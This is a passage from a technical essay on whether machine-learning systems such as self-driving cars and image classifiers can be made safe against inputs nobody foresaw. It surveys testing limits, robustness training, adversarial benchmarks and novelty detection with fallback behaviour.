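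Butler and Finelli found that the limit is milder for programs that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. A program with one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A bank can test a loan model quickly by running it on a million old applications, but as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also determine whether each answer was correct. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and its records contain few unusual applicants.

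The 3/n bound also holds only if the system and its use stay the same. Strigini (2025) makes this point about the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. In the same discussion, Philip Koopman (2025), a specialist in self-driving car safety, warns that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the earlier experience. A company that spent 12 years collecting 275 million miles would in practice have tested hundreds of versions of its car, each for a short distance. Freezing the software would solve this problem, but it would stop the company from fixing the faults it found.

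A large commercial fleet can cover these distances much faster than a hundred test cars. But its evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers, so it can't justify the decision to put them on the road. Carmakers therefore also look for other evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW needs less driving because it tests redundant components separately. This approach requires assumptions about whether the components fail together.

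### Fixing surprises one by one

Repairing failures as they are found can take too long to make a system safe, even if nobody has to prove that it is safe. Butler and Finelli examined this process using data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth, but each remaining bug was rarer than the one before and took longer to appear. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

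This calculation assumes that a program has a few dozen bugs at most, but driving may involve many more kinds of problem. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The developers drive each car a billion miles and fix every surprise they encounter.

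The first car meets each kind of surprise about ten times, so its developers have a good chance of fixing them all. The second car meets only 1% of its kinds of surprise. After its developers fix all of those, it can go 1.01 million miles between surprises, up from 1 million.

The same reasoning works for numbers in between. If there are N kinds of surprise and each occurs on average once in m miles, the total rate is N/m. A given kind has a probability of e^(−T/m) of staying hidden during T miles of testing, so the rate that remains after the repairs is

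(N/m) × e^(−T/m)

The table applies this formula to a billion miles of testing, for cars that all start with one surprise per million miles.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles between occurrences of each kind | Kinds found in testing | Miles between surprises after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 100 | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 632 | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 952 | 1.1 million |
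| 100,000 | 100 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |

The developers of the last car make nearly ten times as many repairs as those of the first and achieve almost nothing. They could find out early that repairs barely help, because hardly any of their surprises would occur twice.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events make up a large share of the total. Nobody has counted the surprises on real roads, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote only that such a distribution could defeat a process of driving until something fails and then fixing it. Liu and Feng (2022), transport researchers at the University of Michigan, describe the dangerous scenarios as "seemingly endless" and treat them as a critical bottleneck for self-driving cars.

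One good reason to expect a heavy tail is that a surprise may be a new combination of ordinary things, as Koopman observes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). If a pedestrian waiting to cross rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then proceed once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay where it is until the sign turns. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include both arrangements. Just 100 ordinary things form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these are harmless or never occur, but even a small fraction of them would make a long list.

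The table assumes that every repair works and that each fixes only one kind of surprise. The first assumption is too optimistic. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model handles everything from camera images to steering, making it hard to work out which new examples would correct a recurring error.

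The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because a model that learns from one strange trailer may get better at recognising others. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise belong to 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing one kind fixes its whole family. Each family then causes a surprise once in a billion miles, so the figures in the last row of the table become those in the second. The developers would achieve 2.7 million miles between surprises without any extra driving. Whether testing is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well a model generalises from cases it has seen to those it hasn't, and the argument for robustness is that designers should build this ability.

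### Narrowing the operational design domain

A narrow operational design domain (ODD) makes unforeseen inputs rarer and testing more informative. If a shuttle drives the same loop all day, its developers can learn a good deal about the next lap from each test lap. In a fenced factory cell, where the company controls everything that enters, unforeseen inputs may almost disappear.

On public roads, the car also has to recognise when it is leaving its ODD. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. It can determine its position by satellite, but it needs computer vision to assess the light and detect fog or rain. Learned vision tends to make more mistakes in uncommon conditions because training favours common ones. The car may therefore fail to recognise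 an unusual kind of fog because it was rare in training, which is also why the car shouldn't be driving in it.

This reply is weaker for limits that a car can check without interpreting images. With only a map, a speedometer and a clock, a car can check that it is on permitted streets, below a set speed and within set hours. A developer who relies on a narrow ODD would do well to define it by such limits wherever possible.

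The car will still encounter new things within these limits. The National Academies call such surroundings an "open world" and give new objects, vehicles and diseases as examples of what can appear in them. A robotaxi with a map of every street in its district may still encounter a type of electric scooter that went on sale last week. A hospital can restrict its scan reader to adults and one model of scanner, but it can't exclude patients with a disease that doctors have yet to describe. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about simple traffic environments, and adds that unknown situations are considerably more likely in a city.

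The benefit of a narrow operational design domain shrinks over time if nobody keeps the system up to date. The National Academies believe that systems in open worlds need both continual retraining and the ability to detect new things, though they expect that detection to remain imperfect.

### Searching for failures in simulation

The 3/n bound applies when engineers wait for failures to occur naturally. Engineers can also search for failures, which is the strongest reason to doubt that rare failures must stay hidden until deployment.

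In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. They generated the pictures in a flight simulator, varying the angle of descent (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

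They used an algorithm to choose the test cases rather than picking them at random. After each round of tests, the algorithm fitted a simple statistical model to predict at which angles and distances the network would fail. It then selected three new cases: one where this prediction was very uncertain, one near the predicted border between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. It favored approaches that are likely in real flights, especially early in the search.

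In 333 rounds, the algorithm found 571 failures among 999 pictures (57.2%). Moss and colleagues estimate that random testing with realistic approaches would have found about six (0.6%).

The network does not miss the runway on 57.2% of real approaches, since the search deliberately concentrated on its weak spots. To recover the real rate, the researchers weighted each combination x of angle and distance by p(x), the likelihood that an aircraft will be in that position:

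failure rate ≈ Σ p(x)g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here g(x) is 1 if the statistical model predicts a failure at x and 0 otherwise. The sums run over a grid of 250,000 combinations, which is feasible because the statistical model takes much less computation than the simulator and the network. The estimated failure rate settled at about 0.58% after little more than 400 tests. On an artificial problem with a known answer, the method came close to that answer within 1,000 tests, whereas ordinary random sampling still could not give an estimate after 252,500.

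Other searches for failures vary the behavior of people around the system. AdvSim, which Dietterich describes, starts from recorded traffic and alters the paths of nearby vehicles to make a self-driving system crash. It increased collisions by 376%. Retraining the system on the altered scenarios still left a collision rate of 17.7%, and it is not known how much further repeated rounds would reduce it.

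Such searches find failures that nobody foresaw, but only within the quantities that engineers choose to vary. For the runway detector, engineers chose angle and distance, and the search found which values made it fail. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and other airports. Each added quantity multiplies the computation required. A grid with 500 values for each of six quantities would have about 16 million billion points, so larger searches would need a more efficient way of sampling.

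The researchers emphasise that the estimated failure rate also depends heavily on their assumptions, including that angles of descent cluster around 3 degrees. Data from real flights could improve these assumptions. The researchers also acknowledge that a simulated runway may differ from a real one, and propose flying a selection of the safe test cases to compare the results.

These improvements would make the estimate more accurate for the quantities the engineers chose, but would not help with a quantity nobody included. If a flock of white birds settles on the runway markings and the simulator has no birds, no setting of angle and distance will reproduce the scene. Such a case has no p(x) in the formula, so it adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, however often it happens. Koopman makes the same criticism of simulation and closed test tracks, each of which "only tests things you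 have thought of".

A search in a simulator can thoroughly explore what Dietterich calls the known unknowns, including combinations of values that no engineer would have tried. But somebody has to fly the aircraft where there are birds to discover that birds matter. Engineers can then add birds to the simulator and search for the flocks that cause trouble, though they still have to wait for anything rarer to turn up.

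## Whether a model can be made robust to what nobody foresaw

Premise 2, that designers can make a model behave more safely even on inputs nobody foresaw, is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Engineers can train a model to handle fog once they know about it, but the premise requires that training also help with disturbances nobody thought of. Researchers can test this by withholding one kind of disturbance from training and then measuring how well the model handles it.

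### How developers train and measure robustness

The simplest method is to train on more varied data. Developers often train a model first on a huge collection of material from the web (pretraining), then on its specific task. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, explains the reasoning with the example of the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. A car's vision model may never have encountered one, but if broad training has taught the model to represent most of what people know about, it should have the features to tell a Onewheel apart from familiar objects.

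Data augmentation creates variety artificially. During training, a program changes each picture at random, for example by rotating it, adding noise or simulating snow, and keeps the original answer. If t is a change drawn at random from the developer's collection, training minimises

average over i and t of L(h(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant way to make vision models robust to corrupted images.

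Adversarial training uses the most damaging changes instead of random ones. The developer specifies a set Δ of allowed changes and minimises

(1/m) × [max over δ in Δ of L(h(x₁ + δ), y₁) + … + max over δ in Δ of L(h(xₘ + δ), yₘ)]

For each picture, an algorithm searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. It does this by shifting all the pixels several times in whichever direction increases the loss, while staying within Δ. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered picture. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this research, gives the standard benchmark setting as 8/255, which means that each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8, a difference a person would barely notice.

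This is the same worst-case calculation that Varshney proposed for safety reserves, applied to pixel changes instead of hospital scanners. It has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to define Δ.

To measure robustness, researchers compare a model's error on ordinary test data with its error on shifted data. Mohseni and colleagues call the increase the distributional error. A model that misreads 3% of scans from the old scanner and 11% from the new one has a distributional error of 8 percentage points.

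ImageNet-C has long been the standard shifted test for photographs. It takes the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. A model's score is evidence of how it handles unforeseen inputs only if its training contained nothing like these corruptions.

### Noise that looks the same to people

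Someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to describe what the researchers wanted from a neural network. They trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

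Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two noises look much alike to people. Training networks on eight kinds of picture at once, with one of the two noises left out, helped very little with the missing noise. Their accuracy on it was 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

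In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined when such preparation does help. They trained networks with various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes helped a lot, because overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like a blur.

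To make "something like" precise, they used the internal features of a trained network. Let f(t) be the average shift in those features when change t is applied to a set of pictures. The distance between a collection of augmentations A and a corruption is then

min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where c ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, a tiny share of training pictures with a certain noise was enough for good performance on that noise. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of augmentations, and for 12 of the 15 corruptions they found a strong tendency for a shorter distance to go with a lower error.

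This raised the suspicion that popular methods did well on ImageNet-C because they happened to resemble its corruptions. The researchers created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while making sure that a network with standard training made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The table gives the error rates for some of the methods they tested. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AugMix blends several common changes, and DeepAugment alters pictures using another network's internal features.

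| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian helped eight times as much on ImageNet-C as on the new corruptions, so a developer who tested it only on ImageNet-C would have overestimated its benefit against the new ones. The broader methods kept more than half of their gains. All seven augmentation methods did worse on the new corruptions than on the old ones, but they still beat standard training. The gains were modest, but this result is much better for premise 2 than the near-total failure in 2018.

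### What web-trained models have already seen

Large vision models now train on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, and they do far better on ImageNet-C than older networks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, asked whether these models handle unfamiliar images better or were already trained on the kinds of corruption in the test. They searched LAION, a public collection of web pictures, and easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. A high score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a web-trained model can handle images unlike those in its training data.

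Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures in matching colours. Another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with scraps of other photographs. The researchers tested 58 vision models on these pictures, again with 16 categories. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

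The best model identified 67.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50, the type of network that Mintun and colleagues used for ImageNet, identified 19.9%. The best person did better than the best model on mosaics, 58.0% to 48.8%, but much worse on pictures partly covered by geometric shapes.

This is the best evidence for premise 2, because the leading models had probably never seen such distortions and nobody had prepared them for this test. The experiment doesn't show that web data alone caused the improvement, since the new models also differ from the old ones in size, design and training method.

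Knowing the distortions in advance still helped a great deal. One large model misclassified 0.2% of the undistorted pictures but about 43% of the distorted ones. Li and colleagues then trained it on 336,000 pictures with exactly these distortions, and its error on them fell to about 12%. The difference of about 30 percentage points is a rough measure of the extra error that comes from not knowing the distortions in advance.

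The models also reached their answers differently from people. They made mistakes on different pictures, and Li and colleagues suspect that some used bits of background when the object was almost entirely covered. Relying on background works well in a test where boats usually appear on water, but it could be dangerous on a motorway, where a boat may have come off its trailer. The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by snow in the background.

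LAION-C tests only one kind of novelty, in which the picture looks strange but the right answer stays the same, as when a picture of a dog is distorted. A car that encounters its first kangaroo may have no correct category to choose, however clear the picture. It can still behave acceptably, which is easier than identifying the animal correctly. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that it slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object.

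If a model has already seen blurred pictures, they are no longer a valid test of how well it generalises, but the exposure is an advantage for safety. Pretraining may also prepare a model by accident for inputs its developers never considered. Suppose nobody at a car company has thought to train or test a model on a piano standing in the road, but the web contains a few photographs of one. The model may have learned from those photographs during pretraining. It is less likely to have seen a vehicle that went on sale last week.

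### Retraining on difficult traffic

Recognising objects is only part of driving, so robustness also has to be tested on a car's decisions. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) tested the decisions of four self-driving systems. They took recordings from several North American cities and selected six-second scenes in which the car had to deal with other vehicles.

For each scene, AdvSim changed the path of one nearby vehicle by varying its starting position, speed, acceleration and steering within realistic limits. It rejected any path that would hit another road user or cross the route the human driver had taken, so a safe way through always remained. A simulator then altered the self-driving car's laser scanner readings to match the new traffic. The self-driving system planned the next five seconds of driving, and AdvSim scored the plan higher for collisions and for departures from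 the human's driving. A search algorithm used these scores to choose each new variation and tried 75 per scene.

The collision rate of the P3 system rose from 8.5% to 32.0%, an increase of 276%. The figure of 376% in Dietterich's talk is the new rate as a percentage of the old one. The researchers chose scenes with a high risk of conflict, and the other vehicles did not react to the car's plan, so neither rate describes normal driving.

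Wang and colleagues then retrained P3 on altered scenes, and its collision rate on such scenes fell to 17.7%. Its collision rate on the original scenes also fell, from 8.5% to 7.3%, so the retraining did not make ordinary driving worse. For comparison, they gave another copy of P3 extra training on difficult real scenes but no altered ones, and its collision rate on the altered scenes fell to 21.1%. This copy achieved about three quarters of the improvement without training on AdvSim's traffic, which is some evidence for premise 2.

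Another test measured how well the retraining carried over to scenes designed against other systems. AdvSim had produced a separate set of scenes for each system, designed to make it crash. The table gives P3's collision rate on each set before and after retraining on scenes designed against P3.

| System the scenes were designed against | P3 before retraining | P3 after retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
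| P3 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 45% |
| IL, which imitates human drivers | 6.8% | 5.3% | 22% |
| NMP, a neural motion planner | 14.0% | 11.6% | 17% |
| PLT, a system built from separate modules | 13.1% | 10.8% | 18% |

P3 also improved on scenes aimed at other systems' weaknesses, but by less than half as much in relative terms. All the scenes involved a vehicle on an unexpected path, so even the other three sets were fairly close to what P3 was trained on and can't show how it would respond to a different kind of hazard, such as a mattress on the road.

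These systems learned to drive from sensor data and maps. A driving model that also learned from text, and reasoned in words before acting, might use knowledge that no driving record contains. For example, it might work out that when a police officer holds a stop sign upside down, the sign is not an instruction to stop. Dietterich expects broadly trained models to represent nearly everything their designers know, including things the designers did not think to mention. But he warns that this knowledge may be unreliable, so a model's fluent explanation of a strange scene could be wrong.

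### Robustness against an attacker

Adversarial robustness has been measured more thoroughly than any other kind. RobustBench, a public ranking, runs the same four attacks on each model and counts the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Standard attacks matter because developers used to test their own defences with attacks that were too weak. *Auto-ART* reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, most had an accuracy under attack more than 10 percentage points lower than their developers had reported.

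In 2025 the National Academies wrote that researchers had been unable to score much above 70% on this benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models published up to 2024. The best score in the main category, which uses small photographs from ten classes and allows changes of up to 8/255, was 75.28%. An attacker could still cause an error on about a quarter of the pictures, even though the developers knew exactly which changes to expect.

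This is less serious for unforeseen inputs than it sounds, because an attacker selects the most harmful of all the allowed changes, and that change would rarely occur by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case might also help with rare accidents. But they advise researchers not to concentrate too much on tiny pixel changes, since a real attacker may rotate a picture or distort it in some new way.

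Resistance to one attack often does not extend to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. The National Academies note that methods for mathematically proving robustness do not scale to large networks.

### Robust yet fragile

The main objection to premise 2 is that preparing for known disturbances can leave a system more exposed to unknown ones. Dietterich calls this "robust yet fragile", drawing on a 2002 theory by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle. Designers optimise a system for cost, weight and performance while protecting it against known hazards. This pushes the design towards the edge of what is feasible, where a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

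Suppose an island town can afford sea walls on its four sides with a combined height of 12 metres. All the recorded storms came from the west, so the town builds a 9-metre wall there and 1-metre walls on the other sides. These walls can withstand a much bigger storm from the west than 3-metre walls on every side could. But a 2-metre surge from the east would flood the town, and the 3-metre walls would have stopped it.

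Something similar can happen in a learned model. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the categories in its training data, as Dietterich points out, and may ignore a detail that becomes important later. Mintun and colleagues tested a network trained on noise that another algorithm had generated to be difficult. Compared with standard training, this method cut the error on one of the new noise corruptions from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on a checkerboard pattern from 49.4% to 56.9%. Some of this difference may be due to other training settings. Geirhos and colleagues also found that training on one distortion sometimes made a network worse on others.

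The choice between methods can introduce fragility too. Patch Gaussian and AugMix have almost the same error on ImageNet-C, 49.3% and 49.2%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have little reason to prefer either. On the new corruptions, the error with Patch Gaussian is more than 4 percentage points higher than with AugMix.

On average, all seven augmentation methods did better than standard training on the new corruptions, including the one that failed on the checkerboard. If optimising against known disturbances generally made models more vulnerable to unknown ones, these methods should have done worse. The objection is still right that robustness to listed disturbances does not guarantee robustness to others, and that it can make a model worse on some of them.

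A likely reason is that a large network can learn about many disturbances at once, whereas the town must take each extra metre of wall in the west from somewhere else. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many irrelevant augmentations raised the error on a corruption much less than adding a few relevant ones lowered it. A developer who doesn't know what is coming can therefore train on a wide range of changes without raising the error much. This reply is weaker for small models, such as those that must run on cheap hardware in a medical device, because they have less capacity.

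### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the small photographs in ten categories and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The comparisons rely on published scores, so differences in training methods may account for part of the gap.

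The best robust model on the small photographs gets 64 of every 1,000 unaltered pictures wrong (93.6% accuracy), while the best ordinary model of any design gets 5 wrong (99.5%).

Whether this price is worth paying depends on how common and how harmful the unusual cases are. Suppose robust training costs a model 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains it 50 points on unusual ones, which make up a share q of all inputs. If every error is equally harmful, the training pays off when

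50q > 8(1 − q), or q > 13.8%

If only one input in 10,000 is unusual, an error on an unusual input would have to do about 1,600 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This is conceivable for a self-driving car, if an ordinary error means braking a little early and an error on an unusual input means hitting a person. It is hard to imagine for a model that reads medical scans, because missing a tumour is just as serious on an ordinary scan as on an unusual one.

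Other kinds of robustness take less away from ordinary performance. Mintun and colleagues note that training for natural corruptions such as noise and blur often slightly improves accuracy on ordinary pictures. P3 also had fewer collisions in its original traffic after retraining. A developer whose main concern is rare accidents should therefore try broader data and varied augmentation first. Adversarial training makes more sense where someone has a motive to deceive the model, as with fraud or forged documents.

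### How large a gain designers can expect

The evidence supports the weak form of premise 2. Designers have made models better at handling disturbances absent from their training, both in photographs and in simulated traffic. The evidence doesn't support the much stronger claim that a designer can choose a level of robustness to unforeseen inputs and then build a model that meets it.

The size of the improvements matters for the calculation with two layers, in which a car's model mishandles 10% of unforeseen inputs and the car causes harm once in a million hours. Making the model ten times better would extend this to 10 million hours. The experiments produced smaller gains:

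| Comparison | Error or collision rate | Improvement factor | Hours per harmful event with the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment with AugMix instead of standard training, on the new corruptions | 57.7% to 48.3% | 1.2 | 1.2 million |
| P3 after retraining, on scenes designed against NMP | 14.0% to 11.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 million |
| The best model on LAION-C instead of a ResNet-50 | 80.1% to 32.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 million |

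The last column is only an illustration, because these tests are deliberately hard and nobody knows whether a model would improve by the same factor in unexpected situations on real roads. But a developer who assumes a tenfold improvement from robust training would be going well beyond these results. The largest gain came from replacing the whole model with a bigger one trained on far more data, which may be too slow or expensive for some products.

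Developers can get a better estimate for their own system by withholding whole families of disturbances until the final test. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting types of disturbance the way researchers split individual examples, with some for training, some for choosing between methods and the rest for the final test. A carmaker might train with rain, glare and dirt on the lens, and test with smoke and a cracked windscreen. If the model does well on the second group, it has learned something more general than how to handle the first.

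The test result would still depend on how closely the withheld disturbances resemble the real surprises. Engineers can withhold only disturbances they have thought of, such as smoke. Mintun and colleagues found that leaving just two of their ten new corruptions out of the test would have removed almost all of Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training.

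## Detecting the unfamiliar and falling back to a safe state

Suppose self-driving car A handles 90% of unfamiliar situations safely but can't detect that they are unfamiliar, so it keeps driving and crashes in the other 10%. Car B can't handle any unfamiliar situation, but it always detects one in time and stops. Which car is safer depends on how often stopping causes a crash. On a quiet residential street that might be 1% of the time, which makes B ten times safer than A. In the fast lane of a motorway at night it might be 20%, which makes A twice as safe as B. A pilotless aircraft can't stop in flight, so B's perfect detection would be of little use there.

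Real cars have both abilities, imperfectly. Let m be the probability that the model mishandles an unforeseen input, d the probability that a detector notices the input, and s the probability that the fallback itself causes harm. If the detector notices the inputs that the model would mishandle no more often than the others, the probability of harm per unforeseen input is

(1 − d) × m + d × s

With m = 10%, d = 80% and s = 1%, this comes to 2.8%, far below the 10% without a detector. But if better training cuts m to 0.5%, the same detector and fallback give 0.9%, which is worse than the model alone. A detector helps only if the fallback is safer than the model. Premise 3, that detectors, fallbacks and people will miss some of the model's failures, means that d stays below 100% and s above zero.

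### Scoring unfamiliarity by distance and by density

Novelty detection means recognising at run time that an input is unlike the known ones. A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Dietterich describes two ways of calculating the score. A distance-based detector measures how far a new input x lies from the nearest example x′ in the training data D:

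min over x′ in D of distance(x, x′)

A density-based detector first estimates P(x), which is high where training examples are plentiful and low where they are scarce. Its score is

−log P(x)

Both work well if the input consists of a few meaningful measurements. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of a program trained to recognize two species of iris, which would easily detect a third, setosa, whose petals are much shorter.

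Pictures are harder, because moving a photograph of a dog sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value and leaves the dog as it was. Detectors therefore usually compare the internal features that a trained network computes from the picture, a list of numbers z. A popular measure, the Mahalanobis distance, compares z with the average features μₖ of each known category k:

min over k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

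Here Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a category. If a feature typically strays from its average by 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to the score. If it typically strays by 2, the same deviation adds only 1. (This assumes that the features vary independently.)

Density estimates can also fail by ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), models trained on photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common things gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that normal inputs need not lie where the density is highest. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads.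 But the coin will almost always produce about 600 heads, so anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a different coin. They therefore tested whether the density was close to its usual value, not just whether it was high, and this detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the difficult cases.

The underlying failure persists. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that it is most pronounced when unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training pictures. This is worrying for a car because the blank side of a white trailer makes a very simple picture.

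### Why new objects can look familiar

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in a collection of small photographs, then showed it all ten. Training had moved the pictures of the six known categories away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters. Most pictures from the four new categories stayed near the centre, among the known clusters rather than outside them, where outliers would be expected. Others landed inside a known cluster, where the network's features can't be used to identify them as new.

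To compare detectors, Dietterich and Guyer used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.597, while a much simpler method scored 0.883. The simpler method flags a picture if even the highest of its logits, the network's raw scores for each category, is low.

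They attribute the successful method's performance to detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On average, about ten features responded strongly to a picture from a known category and only six to a picture from a new one. They liken this to a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, who raised some kittens among vertical lines and others among horizontal ones. A cat from the vertical group would play with a rod held upright but ignore it when it was horizontal.

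If a detector relies on familiarity, it should raise false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on another set of photographs by blurring the known objects, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They also expect a detector to miss a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar one produces a high logit for the whole picture. A mattress next to a parked car might therefore go undetected. They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one.

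Broader training helps networks detect unfamiliar inputs, as it does with robustness. A network trained on ten categories detected images from ten new ones with an AUROC of 0.757, and adding 80 more categories to its training raised this to 0.886. The extra categories came from the same collection of photographs as the ten new ones, so they may have prepared the network unusually well.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". They trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at detecting dogs. Using the network's uncertainty instead causes other errors, because the network can be uncertain about an ambiguous known object and confident about a new one that closely matches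 a known category. Keeping only the features that best revealed one kind of novelty improved detection of that kind by more than 10 percentage points on average, but could make detection of another kind worse. A developer would therefore have to know which kind of novelty to expect before choosing the features.

This is a strong argument against relying on a detector alone, but a weaker one against using a detector at all. The detector in the opening calculation misses a fifth of unforeseen inputs, yet it still prevents most of the harm when the model is poor and the fallback is good.

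Developers can't know before deployment how many unfamiliar inputs their detector will miss. The National Academies suggest testing both the detector and the system's robustness on examples withheld from training, but nobody can check in advance that these examples are representative of the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter. Novel examples are also hard to reserve for testing, because a developer who has examples of a novel object will usually want to train on them, and the object is then no longer novel to the system.

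### Current miss rates and false alarms

Any detector can catch more unfamiliar inputs by raising more false alarms, so researchers fix one rate and measure the other. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures it missed.

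| Set of unfamiliar pictures | Missed by the best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|
| iNat-OOD Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set consists of 655 pictures that ImageNet's makers had mislabelled because the right label was not among its 1,000 categories. One is a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. These pictures had already misled people, so unsurprisingly they are hard for machines too. On the other hand, the researchers picked the best detector for each row after seeing the results, which nobody can do for unfamiliar inputs that have not yet appeared.

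Some newer models match pictures with words, so a detector can check whether a picture fits a name outside the known categories better than any name inside them. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model generate about 19,600 such names, and the best system still missed 51.3% of the pictures of new objects. When they supplied the correct names, it missed 6.0%. The system needed those names to detect most of the new objects, but nobody can supply names for objects they haven't foreseen.

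The harm from failing to detect an unfamiliar input depends on the task. A self-driving car that mistakes a new model of van for an older one will probably still respond correctly, but if a system that reads medical scans mistakes a rare disease for a common one, it may send the patient for the wrong treatment.

Detectors for road anomalies have improved a great deal. *LARAD* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.51% on one test with the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, compared with 40.8% for a method from 2022. But good results in one setting don't reliably predict results in another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), one detector missed 2.4% of a set of unfamiliar pictures when the known categories were pet breeds, and 98.9% of the same set when the known pictures were satellite images.

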